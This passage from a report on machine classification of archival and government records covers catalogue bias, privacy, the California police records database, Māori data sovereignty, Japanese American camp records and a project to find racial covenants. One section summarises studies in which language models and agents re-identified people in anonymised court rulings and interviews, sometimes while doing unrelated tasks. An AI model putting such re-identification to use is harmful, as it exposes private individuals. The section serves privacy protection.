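Bias can also come from the vocabulary. Until 2021 the Library of Congress used the heading "Illegal aliens", which many librarians considered demeaning. A classifier trained on earlier catalogue records would learn to assign that heading to new books about migrants. Some libraries have adopted vocabularies that better suit particular communities, such as the Māori subject headings in New Zealand, but a model trained on older records will have few examples of those terms.

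In *Exploring Computational Descriptions for Metadata Creation for E-Books*, Schumann, Kühler and Mergel (2026) interviewed people involved in the Library of Congress's experiments, who warned that a program could suggest biased subjects and that the bias would persist unless a cataloguer noticed it. The interviewees were also concerned about harmful language in the older texts used for training.

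Bias in what a description leaves out is much harder to correct than an outdated heading, which the archive can search for and replace everywhere. Havens, Terras and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Capabilities and Limitations of Machine Learning for Identifying Bias*, give an example from the University of Edinburgh's archive catalogue, which describes a group portrait of "Laurencin, Apollinaire, and Picasso and his mistress". The unnamed woman was Fernande Olivier, an artist's model who later wrote a memoir of her years with Picasso. Software that correctly extracted every name from this description would index the other three people and leave her out, because her name is not in the text.

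### Labels for pictures

Photographs often have no text, so software has to label them from the image. The labels it can give depend on the categories its developers chose. Evans, Thomas and colleagues (2022), in *National-AI Enabled Repository for Wales*, tested two models on historical photographs. One used a list of 99 everyday objects, and the other used ImageNet, a standard list of 1,000 categories.

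The ImageNet list has only three categories for people: groom, baseball player and scuba diver. A model limited to this list could label a wedding photograph "groom" but never "bride", so a collection it labelled would appear to contain many married men and no married women.

Newer models write captions in ordinary sentences, which removes this limit, but the captions can include guesses. A caption for a 1950s hospital photograph might call a woman in a white coat a nurse when she was a doctor. The index would then list her as a nurse, and a historian searching for early women doctors would miss her. If the caption gave her race, that would also be a guess based on her appearance.

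Guesses from names can go wrong in a similar way. *Disentangling Algorithmic Bias from Archival Artifacts* (2026) fills gaps in records from the Metropolitan Museum in New York by looking up artists' first names in a dictionary of male and female names. The researchers put the error rate at about 4% and warn that it is higher for non-Western names. They left 41% of their sample as "unknown" instead of guessing, so a search limited to women artists would omit any woman in that group. Leaving out works with no named maker would be worse still, since they include much of the domestic craft that women produced.

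The accuracy of a caption is also hard to judge because people describe the same picture differently. Evans and colleagues asked groups of people to label one photograph and received 54 labels, 41 of which were unique. A true caption can therefore omit what a particular reader is looking for.

### Detecting biased description

Archives could use software to write new descriptions and also to find existing ones that are biased. The simplest method is to search for words on a list. DE-BIAS, a project funded by the European Union, compiled a vocabulary of harmful terms in five languages, with notes on why each is a problem, and built a tool that looks for them in the catalogues of museums, libraries and archives. Such a tool can search millions of entries and show which word led to each match. But some words, such as "queer", are offensive in one setting and not in another, so a person still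 has to judge each match.

A word list would also miss one of Havens and colleagues' examples, a description of Dr Susan Binnie Anderson, because none of its words is offensive. It says that as "a young married woman with two small children" she found it difficult to continue her medical career, and that a return to full-time medicine "just wasn't to be". Any bias lies in presenting her difficulty as natural and saying nothing about her husband or the medical profession.

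Havens and colleagues tried to detect this subtler kind of bias with a classifier. Five people marked up 11,888 descriptions from the Edinburgh catalogue for stereotypes and omissions, such as an unnamed wife or mistress. The researchers then trained several classifiers on the combined labels. They avoided language models because a model trained on other text could have brought in biases from outside the catalogue. The classifier did slightly better when it also received the output of programs that had marked gendered words and people's names.

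| Comparison | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator against another (average) | 49% | 42% | 43% |
| One annotator against the combined labels (average) | nearly 100% | 66% | 79% |
| Best classifier against the combined labels | 89% | 67% | 76% |

The classifier's F1 does not show that it recognises bias better than people do, even though it is far higher than the agreement between annotators. In the second row, the combined labels include nearly everything that any annotator marked, while a typical annotator marked only two-thirds of it. The classifier learned this broad standard and was tested against it. An archivist using it would probably disagree with many suggestions that the test counted as correct.

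The best classifiers reached an F1 of 84% for stereotypes but only 68% for omissions, although they had more than twice as many training examples of omissions. Omissions are probably harder to detect because the evidence is not in the text. A reader often has to know about a woman's work already to see that a description leaves it out.

Havens and colleagues discussed the results with ten of the university's archivists, curators and other staff, and concluded that bias depends on context, changes over time and cannot be eliminated. Staff could still use the software to find patterns across a catalogue too large to read. It seems better suited to choosing which descriptions an archivist should look at first than to rewriting them.

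### Whether a poor index is better than none

Despite these faults, current software may still be worth using, because many collections will get a machine-made index or none at all. The Library of Congress adds about 10,000 items to its collections every day, and Havens and colleagues note that only a fraction of its roughly 3,200 staff are cataloguers. One person Schumann and colleagues interviewed argued that a high error rate can be acceptable for material "we were never going to process".

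The argument is especially strong for people whom archivists have neglected. Hand-written catalogues often name the official who signed a letter but not the people it was about. A program that extracts every name it can read would index a tenant or a patient as readily as a minister. Even if it found only 60% of the tenants, it would improve on a catalogue that named none.

But a poor index can also mislead. A reader who searches it and finds nothing may conclude that her family is not in the files, whereas without an index she would know that she had to go through them. An archive may also treat the collection as finished and move its cataloguers elsewhere.

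Public corrections may not help the people who need them most. The National Archives lets users correct names in its 1950 census index, but they have to find a record before they can correct it. Families with an experienced genealogist will therefore get more corrections than others. FamilySearch and Ancestry made their own index of the census and, according to The FH Guide, cut the number of fields that volunteers reviewed from 70 to 12 because the handwriting software was doing well. Good average accuracy could hide much worse results for some groups.

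An archive could test whether its index helps by choosing people it knows are in the records, for example from family lists that a community has kept. One group of searchers would look for them with the new index, and another would use only the old catalogue. The archive should count how many people each group found, how long the searches took, and how often a searcher wrongly concluded that no record existed. The 1950 census would suit such a test because, as Macchi reports, it includes 33,215 images of separate forms for Indian reservations. The National Archives could compare results for the people on those forms with results for everyone else.

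The test would need to report each group's results separately. Suppose searchers using the old catalogue found 10% of the people in each of two groups, and searchers using the index found 80% of the first group and 50% of the second. Both groups would be much easier to find, but the gap between them would have grown from zero to 30 percentage points. The archive should publish the index and spend most of its correction budget on the second group.

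## How classification itself can expose people

Machine classification can harm people's privacy even when every label is correct and no redaction is missing, because it makes records easier for anyone to find. If software indexes a woman's 1931 letter about fishing licences, her great-grandson can find it, and so can anyone else who is curious about the family.

### Public facts that were hard to find

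Suppose a man appears in a 1974 court list, a hospital's register of unpaid bills and a school's letter about his son. The records are in three different archives, all open to the public, but a nosy neighbour would have to guess that each record existed and travel to read it. With a shared name index, the neighbour can find all three records in one search.

American lawyers call the man's earlier protection "practical obscurity". The government used the phrase in *U.S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), and the U.S. Supreme Court adopted it. A CBS journalist had asked the FBI for the criminal record of Charles Medico, whose family's company had allegedly won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. The FBI held such records, known as rap sheets, on more than 24 million people. An appeals court thought Medico had little privacy left to protect, because arrests and convictions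 are public events.

The Supreme Court disagreed. It saw a "vast difference" between records that someone might find by searching courthouses and police stations across the country and a computerised summary in one place. It reasoned that nobody would need to ask the FBI for the summary if the facts were so easy to get. It ruled that agencies could withhold private citizens' rap sheets as a category, without weighing each case. Vile (2009) explains in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* that Justice Blackmun was reluctant to go that far. He thought disclosure might be right if, for example, a candidate for Congress had a conviction for tax fraud.

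The ruling interprets freedom of information law, so it doesn't stop an archive from indexing records that are already open. But the Court also asked whether the information would show the public what the government was doing, and an archive could apply the same test to an index. An index of the officials who signed deportation orders would easily meet it. An index of the people they deported is a harder case, because it would mainly reveal facts about private individuals, though their families may have the best reason to want it.

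Some archives deliberately keep personal information hard to find. *Unlocking digital archives* (Jaillant and Caputo, 2022) describes the British Library's plan to let researchers read the poet Wendy Cope's emails one file at a time. The collection has 25,556 emails, so nobody could quickly look up everyone she wrote to. The same restriction prevents historians from analysing the emails by computer, and reading rooms exclude people who can't travel. Jaillant and Caputo think archives have become too cautious.

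### The California police database

A coalition of journalists, universities and lawyers in California has built a searchable index of very sensitive police records. Laws passed in 2018 and 2021 gave the public a right to see files on police shootings, serious uses of force and certain kinds of misconduct, but people had to request them from each agency. The coalition asked nearly 700 agencies for their files. CalMatters (2025) reported that in August 2025 it published about 1.5 million pages from 12,000 cases as the Police Records Access Project. Language models helped sort the documents into cases, find the date of each incident and identify its type.

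The public has benefited greatly from the database. People have searched it more than eight million times, and reporters have produced over 100 stories from the records, according to the Online Journalism Awards' *Police Records Access Project*. One public defender learned that a sheriff's deputy had taken part in an earlier beating that led to a large settlement. The project's software also compares the files with state statistics on police violence, which has revealed thousands of cases that agencies might not otherwise have handed over, according to staff of the broadcaster KQED in Current's *How AI-assisted workflows are unlocking California police records*. However, the database has fallen behind. In 2026 its newest case was from September 2024, AM 1380 The Answer's *California spent millions on a police transparency website* reported.

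The files also name victims and witnesses. Agencies may remove these people's identities before releasing a file, but they often failed to, according to the data scientist Tarak Shah in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *Pulling Back the Curtain on LLMs & Policing Data* (2025). The group helped build the database. The team received files containing the names of sexual assault survivors, the home addresses of witnesses and Social Security numbers. Few people would have seen these mistakes when each file was available only on request from one agency, but a statewide search engine could have shown them to anyone who searched for the name.

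The team therefore used language models to look for personal details before publication. KQED explains that the database leaves files with unredacted details out of its search results and ranks officers above bystanders with the same name. Team members also removed more information about victims of sexual assault and domestic violence. The database does not yet include photographs, audio or video. Anyone can ask the project to remove information they think should be private, according to LAist's *Thousands of once-secret police records are now public*.

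These safeguards hide some of what the law was meant to reveal, and a few cases show no files at all. If a police department carelessly leaves a witness's Social Security number in a misconduct report, the whole report can disappear from the search results, which may protect the department's own officers.

HRDAG gives no recall figure for personal details, so it is unclear how many the models missed. Staff checked the dates and case types against a sample they had read themselves, and reviewed every case that the software classified as misconduct. Shah writes that the team valued precision over recall because mistakes had serious consequences. For personal details, recall should matter more, since a published address does more harm than a file hidden by mistake.

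### Identifying people after their names are removed

Removing a name may not be enough to protect someone. *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling* (Charpentier and Lison, 2025) distinguishes direct identifiers, such as a name or phone number, from quasi-identifiers, such as a job or nationality, which identify a person only when combined.

Suppose a court publishes a ruling that omits the applicant's name but describes her as a vet who moved from Hungary to a town with 20,000 adults. About 10,000 of them are women, 20 of the women are vets, and only one of those vets is from Hungary. If a local newspaper once profiled the town's Hungarian vet, a reader can learn her name by combining the two texts.

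Software that groups related records can help reveal who someone is. In California, a sheriff's report might call a witness "the owner of the bakery opposite" while the coroner's report on the same death names the bakery. The database would put both reports in one case, as most readers need, but someone reading them together could then work out who she is.

Matching such details used to take skill and patience. *Anonymity at Risk* (Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus, 2023) tested whether language models could do it with rulings of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. The models identified one person across 7,673 rulings, and court staff checked the answers. The researchers also tested seven rulings that people had already traced to named individuals through newspaper reports. When given relevant extracts from the news coverage, GPT-4 identified five of the seven, though it gave the full name only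 once.

The Swiss team concluded that the risk was minimal for now. But its models had no web search, and it tried GPT-4 on only 50 of the 7,673 rulings. The seven traced cases suggested that the main obstacle was finding the right articles, which newer systems can do without help.

*Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation* (Charpentier and Lison, 2025) describes a newer test, in which a small language model tried to restore identifying details that people had masked by hand in 127 rulings of the European Court of Human Rights. The model could consult legal summaries and articles about the cases, and in one of the test's two versions it could also consult the original rulings.

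| Masked detail | Restored with general background | Restored with the originals available |
|---|---|---|
| Direct identifiers | 7% | 82% |
| Quasi-identifiers | 16% | 55% |
| All | 15% | 57% |

Without the originals, the model was worst at restoring the details that identify people directly. The right-hand column shows a worst case, but this can occur when an agency publishes a file, withdraws it and releases a redacted version, as with the Epstein files. The percentages are shares of masked details restored, not of people identified. A larger model would probably have restored more.

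Tests that let models search the web have produced more worrying results. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used widely available models to link six of 24 anonymised interviews with scientists to specific published works, which in some cases identified the scientist. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, October 2026) reports a larger test on 822 invented interviews, each based on public information about a real person. The best models named the right person in about 48% of them.

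That figure is too high for most government records. The people in the test had introduced themselves on a public forum and linked to web pages about themselves, whereas a tenant in a 1980s housing file may not appear online at all. When Wen and Li examined 1,250 real interviews, they could verify only 43 matches (3.4%), although nobody knows how many more were possible. The tenant's risk will grow as archives and newspapers put more old material online.

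Wen and Li masked the named people, places and organisations in a sample of interviews that models had identified, but at least one model could still identify 85% of the interviews. Replacing true details with plausible false ones halved the models' average accuracy, but an archive can't do this, because the record would no longer be reliable evidence. *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) also found that even the best anonymisation tools were far from perfect, partly because they left in quasi-identifiers.

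*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents sometimes identified people while doing ordinary tasks. An archive's own chatbot could do the same when a historian asks only for a summary of an anonymised file. Instructions to respect privacy would help only partly. In Wen and Li's test, they reduced correct identifications from 75% to 22%, but in 37% of the answers that withheld the name, the model had already found it during its search. An archive testing such a chatbot should therefore inspect what it retrieves as well as its answers.

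Nyffenegger and colleagues recommend that courts regularly try to identify people in their own rulings before publishing them. An archive could do the same with its records and visibly redact details that readers don't need, for example by changing "a Hungarian vet" to "[a professional]". A record that passes this test can still become identifiable later through a better model or a newly digitised newspaper, and the archive can't recall it once it is published.

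### Letting software read unreviewed records

A classifier has to read records to find the sensitive ones, so an archive must give it the files before anyone knows which are dangerous. If the software runs on a supplier's computers, a copy of every file leaves the archive. Khuhro and colleagues quote a 1973 US government report that warned of a new class of record keepers who did technical work and were remote from the people in the records, a description that fits AI suppliers well.

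The UK's National Archives held back the most sensitive files in its suppliers' trial. A department can't do that in a real sensitivity review, because the purpose of the review is to find those files.

It could instead remove personal details from each file before sending it. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025) reports that GPT-5 could still do its tasks well with about 86% of the sensitive details redacted, compared with 19% for a very small model. But those tasks were ordinary conversations and legal and medical questions, whereas in sensitivity review the personal details are often the reason for withholding a record. Without the name and the setting, no model could tell from Mr Haddad's helpfulness that he was an informant.

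Processing the records on the archive's own computers is safer, and the National Archives' trial suggests that it doesn't have to reduce accuracy. For early tests, staff can use artificial records like Project Kestrel's instead of real ones.

Even when the work stays on site, the classifier's results need protection. A list of everything it marked as sensitive would be useful to a thief. In the earlier example of 1,000 records, 20 of them sensitive, a thief opening files at random would find a sensitive one about once in 50 tries. With the classifier's list of 40 records, 15 of them truly sensitive, the thief would find one about three times in eight. If the list also quoted the sensitive passages, the thief could read them without opening the files.

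An archive needs some record of these decisions so that it can explain them later. It can reduce the danger by storing file numbers and categories without the passages, keeping the list separate from the files and limiting access to the reviewers who need it. The public catalogue can also reveal something about a man if it lists a file under his name and gives "health" as the reason for closing it.

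The trained model can also retain personal information. A classifier that counts words may store an unusual surname from the training records in its vocabulary. Large language models can memorise whole passages and repeat them in their answers, as Stanford HAI's *Data Privacy and Foundation Models* warns.

Developers can reduce this risk during training. *Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling* (2025) describes a way to train models on medical records and court judgments that avoids memorising direct and indirect identifiers. This method gave the best balance between privacy and usefulness among those compared.

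Deleting the training copies protects the full records from theft, but it doesn't remove what the model has learned. A contract with a supplier should therefore cover the copies, the backups and any model trained on them, and forbid the supplier from reusing that model for other customers. If the training data included a record closed for 120 years, the archive may have to restrict the model for as long.

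## Records about Indigenous peoples and other communities

Most privacy rules protect individuals. Reviewers look for a person's name, address or illness, and the protection usually ends once that person has probably died. A community may also want to protect information that belongs to all its members, such as the location of a burial ground or the descent of its families, and its reasons may never expire. Software that searches for names and identity numbers would not flag a map of the burial ground, because the map contains neither.

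Communities can also want more openness than an agency does. In 1942 the US government began forcing over 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry, two-thirds of them citizens, into ten camps. According to LAist's *Yes, the Census Bureau Helped Make the Japanese American Internment Possible*, it could act so fast largely because senior Census Bureau officials shared information. Because of this history, a family might object to a table of residents by ancestry that a statistician would consider harmless. But activists later used the government's own records to prove that military necessity had not justified the detentions, and former prisoners won redress, so their descendants have good reasons to open such records as well as to guard them.

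The people described in a record may also disagree with the agency about its subject. The police files from the Tule Lake camp in California include an index card for Masao Kawate, a prisoner there. The card begins with the word "Registration" and records a 25-day sentence. *Truth in Exile* (Farrell, 2023) reports that students traced his arrest to his refusal to answer a questionnaire about his loyalty to the United States. A classifier trained on the cards would learn to file his case under "registration", but his family might look for it under "protest".

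### Indigenous authority over data

Indigenous data sovereignty is the right of an Indigenous people to govern the collection, ownership and use of data about its members, lands and culture, even when a government holds the data. In a classification project, this means the people decide how the records may be used before the software reads any of them. For example, an iwi (a Māori tribe) might let an archive index its land files but forbid the software supplier to train a commercial model on them.

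The CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, turn this right into four requirements: collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Under authority to control, communities would define a classifier's categories for their records. If an archive indexed records about eel fishing, for example, iwi representatives would decide whether customary harvests belonged under "Fisheries" or in a category of their own. Under collective benefit, the archive would have to measure how many useful records the software helped iwi researchers find, as well as how many staff hours it saved.

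Traditional Knowledge Labels, developed by the organisation Local Contexts, are notices that a community attaches to material from its culture to tell others how to treat it. With one of these labels, a community asks people to use the material only at certain times of year. A sensitivity classifier normally chooses between "open" and "closed", but an archive applying this label would show a winter story in its catalogue in winter and hide it in summer. The software could not work out this rule from the story's text, so the community would have to supply it. The labels have no legal force of their own, so they work only if archives and readers respect them.

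Some communities also have rules about handling the records themselves. Te Tumu Paeroa, which manages land for Māori owners, gave its digitising team a vessel of water so the team could remove tapu, a sacred restriction, after working with old files. Te Tumu Paeroa's *Taonga transition* suggests that machine learning could help process succession orders, which determine who inherits interests in Māori land.

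### The New Zealand trial

From February to July 2022, New Zealand's national archive tested whether software could choose a record's disposal authority and find information of interest to Māori. The second aim came from the government's duties under Te Tiriti o Waitangi, its 1840 treaty with Māori. Archives New Zealand's *Archives in the cloud* (2024) describes the results.

The Ministry for Primary Industries supplied about 1,400 records from the late 1990s on preparations for Y2K, the risk that computers would misread the year 2000. Its staff had already categorised each record by hand. Amazon Web Services and Microsoft (working through the company Insight) each built a system free of charge.

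Microsoft's system was 35–45% accurate after training on 100 documents and 75–85% accurate after 1,000. Amazon's fifth and final version reached 88%. *Document Understanding Proof of Concept* (Hind, 2022), Amazon's own account, gives the number of records in each category. The largest had 495 of the 1,391 records, so a program that put every record in it would have been about 36% accurate. Microsoft's system did little or no better than that after training on 100 documents.

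The later results were much better, but the test was easy in some ways. All the records came from one project and fell into only ten categories, whereas the New Zealand government as a whole has thousands. Two of the ten contained 71% of the records, and the two smallest had seven and three. For the category with seven, Amazon trained its model on four records and tested it on one. Hind reports an average recall of 78%, ten percentage points below the accuracy. The gap probably reflects poor results in the small categories.

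Amazon's system also marked about 89,000 instances of personal data in the 1,277 documents it could process, about 70 per document. Many were false positives. When the software converted a spreadsheet to plain text, a row of figures could look like a bank account or credit card number. It also counted dates as personal data, although few were likely to be dates of birth. The test data had no examples prepared to test detection of New Zealand passport, tax or health numbers, so the trial did not show whether the software could find them.

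Neither system could judge whether a record mattered to Māori. Hind explains that nobody had specified which Māori terms to look for, so Amazon's team chose the top terms from Ngā Upoko Tukutuku, the Māori subject headings that libraries use. The team also added some fishing terms, because the records came from the fisheries ministry, and a list of iwi names from the national statistics office. Māori experts had helped to create the headings, but Amazon, as the supplier, chose which 20 to 30 of them the software would look for.

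The team then searched sample documents for these words and trained a model on the lines that contained them. In Amazon's own test the model had an F1 of over 99%, but this mainly measured how well it reproduced a word search. When people checked its results on 57 other documents, 36% of the iwi names and 16% of the subject terms it identified were false positives.

One document contained the word "tikanga" more than 500 times. Tikanga means customary values and practices, or the right way of doing things. The count alone would not show whether the document was a detailed account of one iwi's customs or a manual with the same standard paragraph pasted into every section. A memo about draining a wetland where families catch eels could matter far more to an iwi and contain none of the chosen words.

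Hind suggested looking for themes instead. A document that mentioned waka (canoes), kai moana (seafood) and hī ika (fishing) could go under "fishing". This would help with words that have several meanings, but someone would still have to decide which themes matter and to whom. The Y2K files were a poor test of the idea, since the software found subject terms in only 21 of the 1,277 documents and iwi names in 51.

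Archives New Zealand concluded that Māori would need to lead in identifying which information was of interest, and that co-design with Māori was essential to future work. It proposed using Traditional Knowledge Labels to guide access to particular collections, and following the government's Algorithm Charter. It noted that the definition of Māori data was still evolving, and that a group of iwi leaders was working to give iwi control of data about themselves.

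In March 2024, it proposed a narrower next step: continuing to classify records under the general disposal authorities, which cover matters common to all agencies, such as finance and staffing. This could save agencies a great deal of work, but would not determine which records matter to Māori.

*Archives NZ: Managing Care Records* reports that the archive has asked outside advisers how to apply Māori data sovereignty to records about people in State care. New Zealand's national museum, Te Papa, has tried using AI to appraise its public records, which go back to 1865, but found this "easier said than done".

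### Police cards from the wartime camps

The US National Archives holds 25,045 index cards to police reports from the Japanese American camps, 63% of them from Tule Lake. A typical card gives the date, type of offence, name, family number and camp address, followed by remarks. *Reframing Digital Curation Practices through a Computational Thinking Framework* (Marciano, Jain and colleagues, 2019) describes several student projects at the University of Maryland to make the cards searchable, in partnership with Densho, an organisation that preserves the history of the camps.

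One project tried to identify cards that the archive should withhold to protect people who were children at the time. The National Archives generally presumes that privacy concerns end after 75 years, but someone who was 12 in 1944 would have been only 87 in 2019. Software converted the scanned cards to text and extracted the names and dates. A second program then looked up each person in two government registers, one compiled when people entered the camps and the other when they left.

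The University of Maryland has published the second program as a teaching exercise. The program withholds a card if either register suggests that the person was a child on the date of the incident. If only the year of birth is available, it adds 19 to that year and withholds the card if the incident happened before the resulting year, so everyone whose card it clears on this basis was at least 18. But the program also adds 19 years when it has a full date of birth, so it withholds cards about 18-year-olds. If it can't find the person in either register, it withholds the card as a precaution.

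In a test on 113 cards, the program marked 28 for withholding, which is surprising because the cards were supposed to have been redacted already. Only one was about a child, and the other 27 were about people the program could not find in the registers. It requires an exact match for a surname and at least one other name, so a misspelling or an initial is enough to prevent a match.

Of the 27 unmatched cards, 22 concerned incidents on 4 November 1943. Three days earlier, 17 prisoners had met officials to negotiate over conditions at Tule Lake. If police wrote names less carefully during unrest, the program would tend to withhold the cards that historians of the protests most need. But the sample may just contain many cards from that day, so an archive should compare the share withheld on different dates before using the rule.

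The program also checks only the person named at the top of the card, so it would not withhold an adult's card because the remarks named a child. The Digital Curation Innovation Center's *DCIC LEADS 2019* (2019) set out a plan to develop the work on 10,000 cards. Another team tried to match people between the registers and had most success using family number and year of birth. Adding that method might reduce the number of cards withheld for lack of data.

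Four students worked on the offence types, which camp staff had recorded inconsistently. They used software to group similar terms and began arranging them in a standard vocabulary. This makes the cards easier to search, but merging "riot" with "rioting" preserves the police's view of what happened. Other students on the project were mapping "networks of resistance", including six women who held a sit-down strike to demand to see their husbands. An archive could store both the police's term and the community's, so that a reader could find the same card under either.

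Densho's deputy director, Geoff Froh, told Farrell that the community saw the research as "reclaiming data that was created about our community without our consent". The project began in 2015, and the University of Maryland College of Information's *Computational Thinking to Unlock the Japanese American WWII Camp Experience* still lists it as ongoing.

### When a community limits access

Densho also worked with the Bancroft Library at the University of California, Berkeley, on the forms the government filled in for each prisoner. *Using AI/Machine Learning to Extract Data from Japanese American Confinement Records* (Elings, Friedman and Singh, 2024) describes how the library scanned the forms of more than 110,000 people and hired a company, Doxie.AI, to extract the text from over 220,000 images.

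The government had already transferred some of this information to punch cards in the 1940s, but had reduced many answers to codes. The cards replaced a person's exact occupation with one of a fixed set of job types and omitted hobbies and skills. Extracting the original answers lets families see the details missing from the cards. The library reports a marked improvement over the old data but gives no error rate.

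The software had trouble with Japanese names because such programs guess unclear letters using language patterns learned mostly from text with English names. Doxie.AI corrected the results with special dictionaries of names and places. The software also had trouble with handwriting and with the six or seven versions of the form.

The library did not ask the public to transcribe the forms online, partly because they recorded prisoners' health conditions, religions and family relationships, which had been disclosed under duress. The software removed Social Security and alien registration numbers from the extracted data, and Doxie.AI did not add the records to its wider training data.

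In August 2022 the library and Densho brought together an advisory group that included former prisoners, descendants, activists, historians and mental health professionals. The group broadly agreed that the records' value to research and the community outweighed the possible harm of opening them, as long as the library explained how the government had collected the information. It did not decide whether different readers should have different levels of access.

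The library's managers still had to approve a plan, and in March 2024, 19 months after the meeting, both the forms and the extracted data remained closed. The community's advice had favoured release, but it was not binding. Waiting can protect people from an irreversible mistake, but some former prisoners may die before they can read their own forms.

### Racial covenants in California

Property deeds can describe a community without naming any of its members. In the first half of the 20th century, many American deeds contained racial covenants, clauses that barred people of particular races from buying or occupying a home. The Supreme Court made these clauses unenforceable in 1948, and the Fair Housing Act banned them in 1968, but they remain in the old deeds. A 2021 California law requires every county to find and redact them while keeping an unredacted copy of each deed.

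Santa Clara County has 84 million pages of property records. *AI for scaling legal reform* (Surani, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team from Stanford and Princeton worked with the county to search the 7.2 million pages from before 1980. The team avoided later deeds, which contained Social Security numbers, and excluded deeds from before 1902 because software could not read the handwriting well enough.

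The team and a contractor labelled 3,801 pages from Santa Clara and several counties in other states, and used 80% of them to train Mistral 7B, a small language model that anyone can download. They compared it with word searches and GPT-3.5, an older commercial model, on 739 other pages.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Search for racial terms | 91.3% | 97.1% |
| Search allowing for misspellings | 99.2% | 89.8% |
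| GPT-3.5, simple question | 99.3% | 77.1% |
| GPT-3.5, with two examples | 92.6% | 96.1% |
| Trained Mistral model | 100% | 99.4% |

Words such as "white" caused problems for the searches because they often appeared in surnames and street names. The trained model used the rest of the page to tell these apart from covenants.

The perfect precision in the test is limited evidence of precision across the full collection. About seven in ten test pages contained a covenant, compared with fewer than two in 1,000 deeds in the full collection, so the test had only about 200 pages without one. Although none of those pages was wrongly marked, the true false-positive rate could have been as high as 1.5%, which would mean about 100,000 wrongly marked pages in the full collection.

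The team therefore checked the results again after running the model on all the deeds. The model had wrongly marked some clauses from the 1960s and 1970s that banned racial discrimination, because its training data contained no such language. Over 90% of these mistakes had a confidence score below 75%, and no known covenant did, so the researchers set the threshold at 75%. They then checked a random sample of 200 of the remaining results and found two mistakes, a precision of 99%.

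The model's recall in the full collection is less certain. The team had found many of its training and test examples by searching for racial terms, so the test may contain too few covenants with unusual wording. In an earlier trial, county staff read 89,000 pages and found about 400 covenants, nearly four times the rate in the model's results. Staff may have started with years in which covenants were common. The county could check whether the model missed covenants by having people read a random sample of the pages it did not flag.

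Running the model took about a week and cost $356. One person would have needed 13.6 years to read the same pages of deeds without a break, which would have cost $1.9 million at the minimum wage. The $356 apparently excludes converting the scans to text, which took 294 hours on four powerful processors and would have added about $2,400 at the same hourly price.

The model cannot redact anything itself. The county recorder's office checks each result and sends it to the county's lawyers, who can approve, correct or reject the redaction. When Surani and colleagues published their findings, the lawyers had confirmed more than 5,200 of roughly 8,600 deeds.

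The search also produced new historical findings. The team estimates that covenants applied to one in three properties in the county in 1950 and that ten developers were responsible for about a third of the covenants. The city of San Jose owned a cemetery that sold burial plots only for white people. The county would have destroyed this evidence if it had deleted the clauses without keeping copies.

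### Who defined the categories

The table compares who chose the categories in these projects and who checked the results.

| Project | Who chose the categories | Who checked or advised |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand, disposal authorities | The archive and agencies, in consultation with communities | Archive staff |
| New Zealand, Māori terms | Amazon's team, from an existing Māori vocabulary | People who checked 57 documents |
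| Maryland camp cards | Camp police, then students who standardised their terms | The university team, with Densho as a partner |
| Bancroft camp forms | The wartime agency that designed the form | Library staff, with a community group advising on access |
| California deeds | State lawmakers, then researchers who labelled examples | County officials and lawyers |

Who should decide whether a record belongs in a category depends partly on the category. California law defines an unlawful covenant, so a county lawyer is well placed to judge one. (The law also covers discrimination on grounds such as religion and sex, but the researchers looked only for race.) "Of interest to Māori" has no comparable legal definition, and an archivist who has never spoken to an iwi has little basis for correcting the software's answer.

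Communities can also search the records themselves. *AI for Scaling Legal Reform* (Surani, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the Stanford research, describes Mapping Prejudice, a Minnesota project in which thousands of volunteers looked for covenants in digitised deeds. The researchers praise such projects for teaching people about local history but doubt that every county could find enough volunteers. A county could use software to find likely covenants and ask residents to help describe them.

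Community control of records is also difficult, because members of a community often disagree. Farrell reports that nationalist gangs at Tule Lake bullied fellow prisoners to get them to go to Japan. The descendants of a bully and of his victim might want different things done with the same police card. A single organisation with the power to close every record could also stop a family from learning about its own past.

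An archive could reduce this risk by giving communities authority over shared categories and public access while letting people request records about their own relatives. It should keep disputed descriptions side by side and record who proposed each one. Before training a classifier, it should agree with the community on who can change a category and who can stop the project. Otherwise, the community may get a say only after a supplier has chosen the wording.

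## Explaining a decision to the archivist

A community that wants to dispute a category needs to know why the software chose it. A model-level explanation describes how a classifier works in general, for example that it counts words, ignores folder names and learned from 90,000 files that staff had labelled. A record-level explanation gives the reasons for one decision, for example that a memo scored as sensitive mainly because it contains the word "informant".

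An archivist needs record-level explanations when she has to accept or reject hundreds of suggestions, and a model-level explanation before she decides whether to use the software on a new collection. Someone who wants to appeal a department's refusal of a freedom of information request needs to know which exemption the department applied and what harm it expects, and would have little use for a list of word weights.

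A historian in 2070 may want to know why an archive has 40 files on a fishing dispute and none on the strike that followed. She needs to know which rules or training data the department used for the whole collection, and what it destroyed, because explanations of the surviving files won't answer her question. Kuppili Venkata and colleagues cite Richard Dunley, who studied the Edwardian Foreign Office's archive and argued that nobody can fully understand an archive without knowing how people selected its contents.

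In the National Archives' trial of selection software, only two of the six products showed how they worked, through open source code and documentation. None explained individual decisions. Two products used a cloud service that picks an algorithm automatically without showing which one. Kuppili Venkata and colleagues attribute the lack of explanations to how new the machine learning features were. They consider record-level explanations the more important kind, and doubt that naming the algorithm does much to justify a decision.

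They also describe a trade-off between accuracy and ease of explanation. A decision tree classifies each record through a fixed series of questions, such as whether it is an email, and a person can follow the same questions to the same answer. A neural network, which passes the text through many layers of calculation, is usually more accurate, but only experts can make sense of it. The trade-off did not appear in the trial, where logistic regression, one of the easier methods to explain, beat every commercial product.

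### A memo scored word by word

The sensitivity classifier in the earlier example had a starting value of −3 and weights of +2.5 for "informant", +1 for "source" and −1.5 for "canteen". Suppose it also has a weight of +1.2 for "minister", and the department treats any record that scores above 0.5 as sensitive. A memo reads: "The minister has asked about the source of the smell in the canteen. Our informant is the cook."

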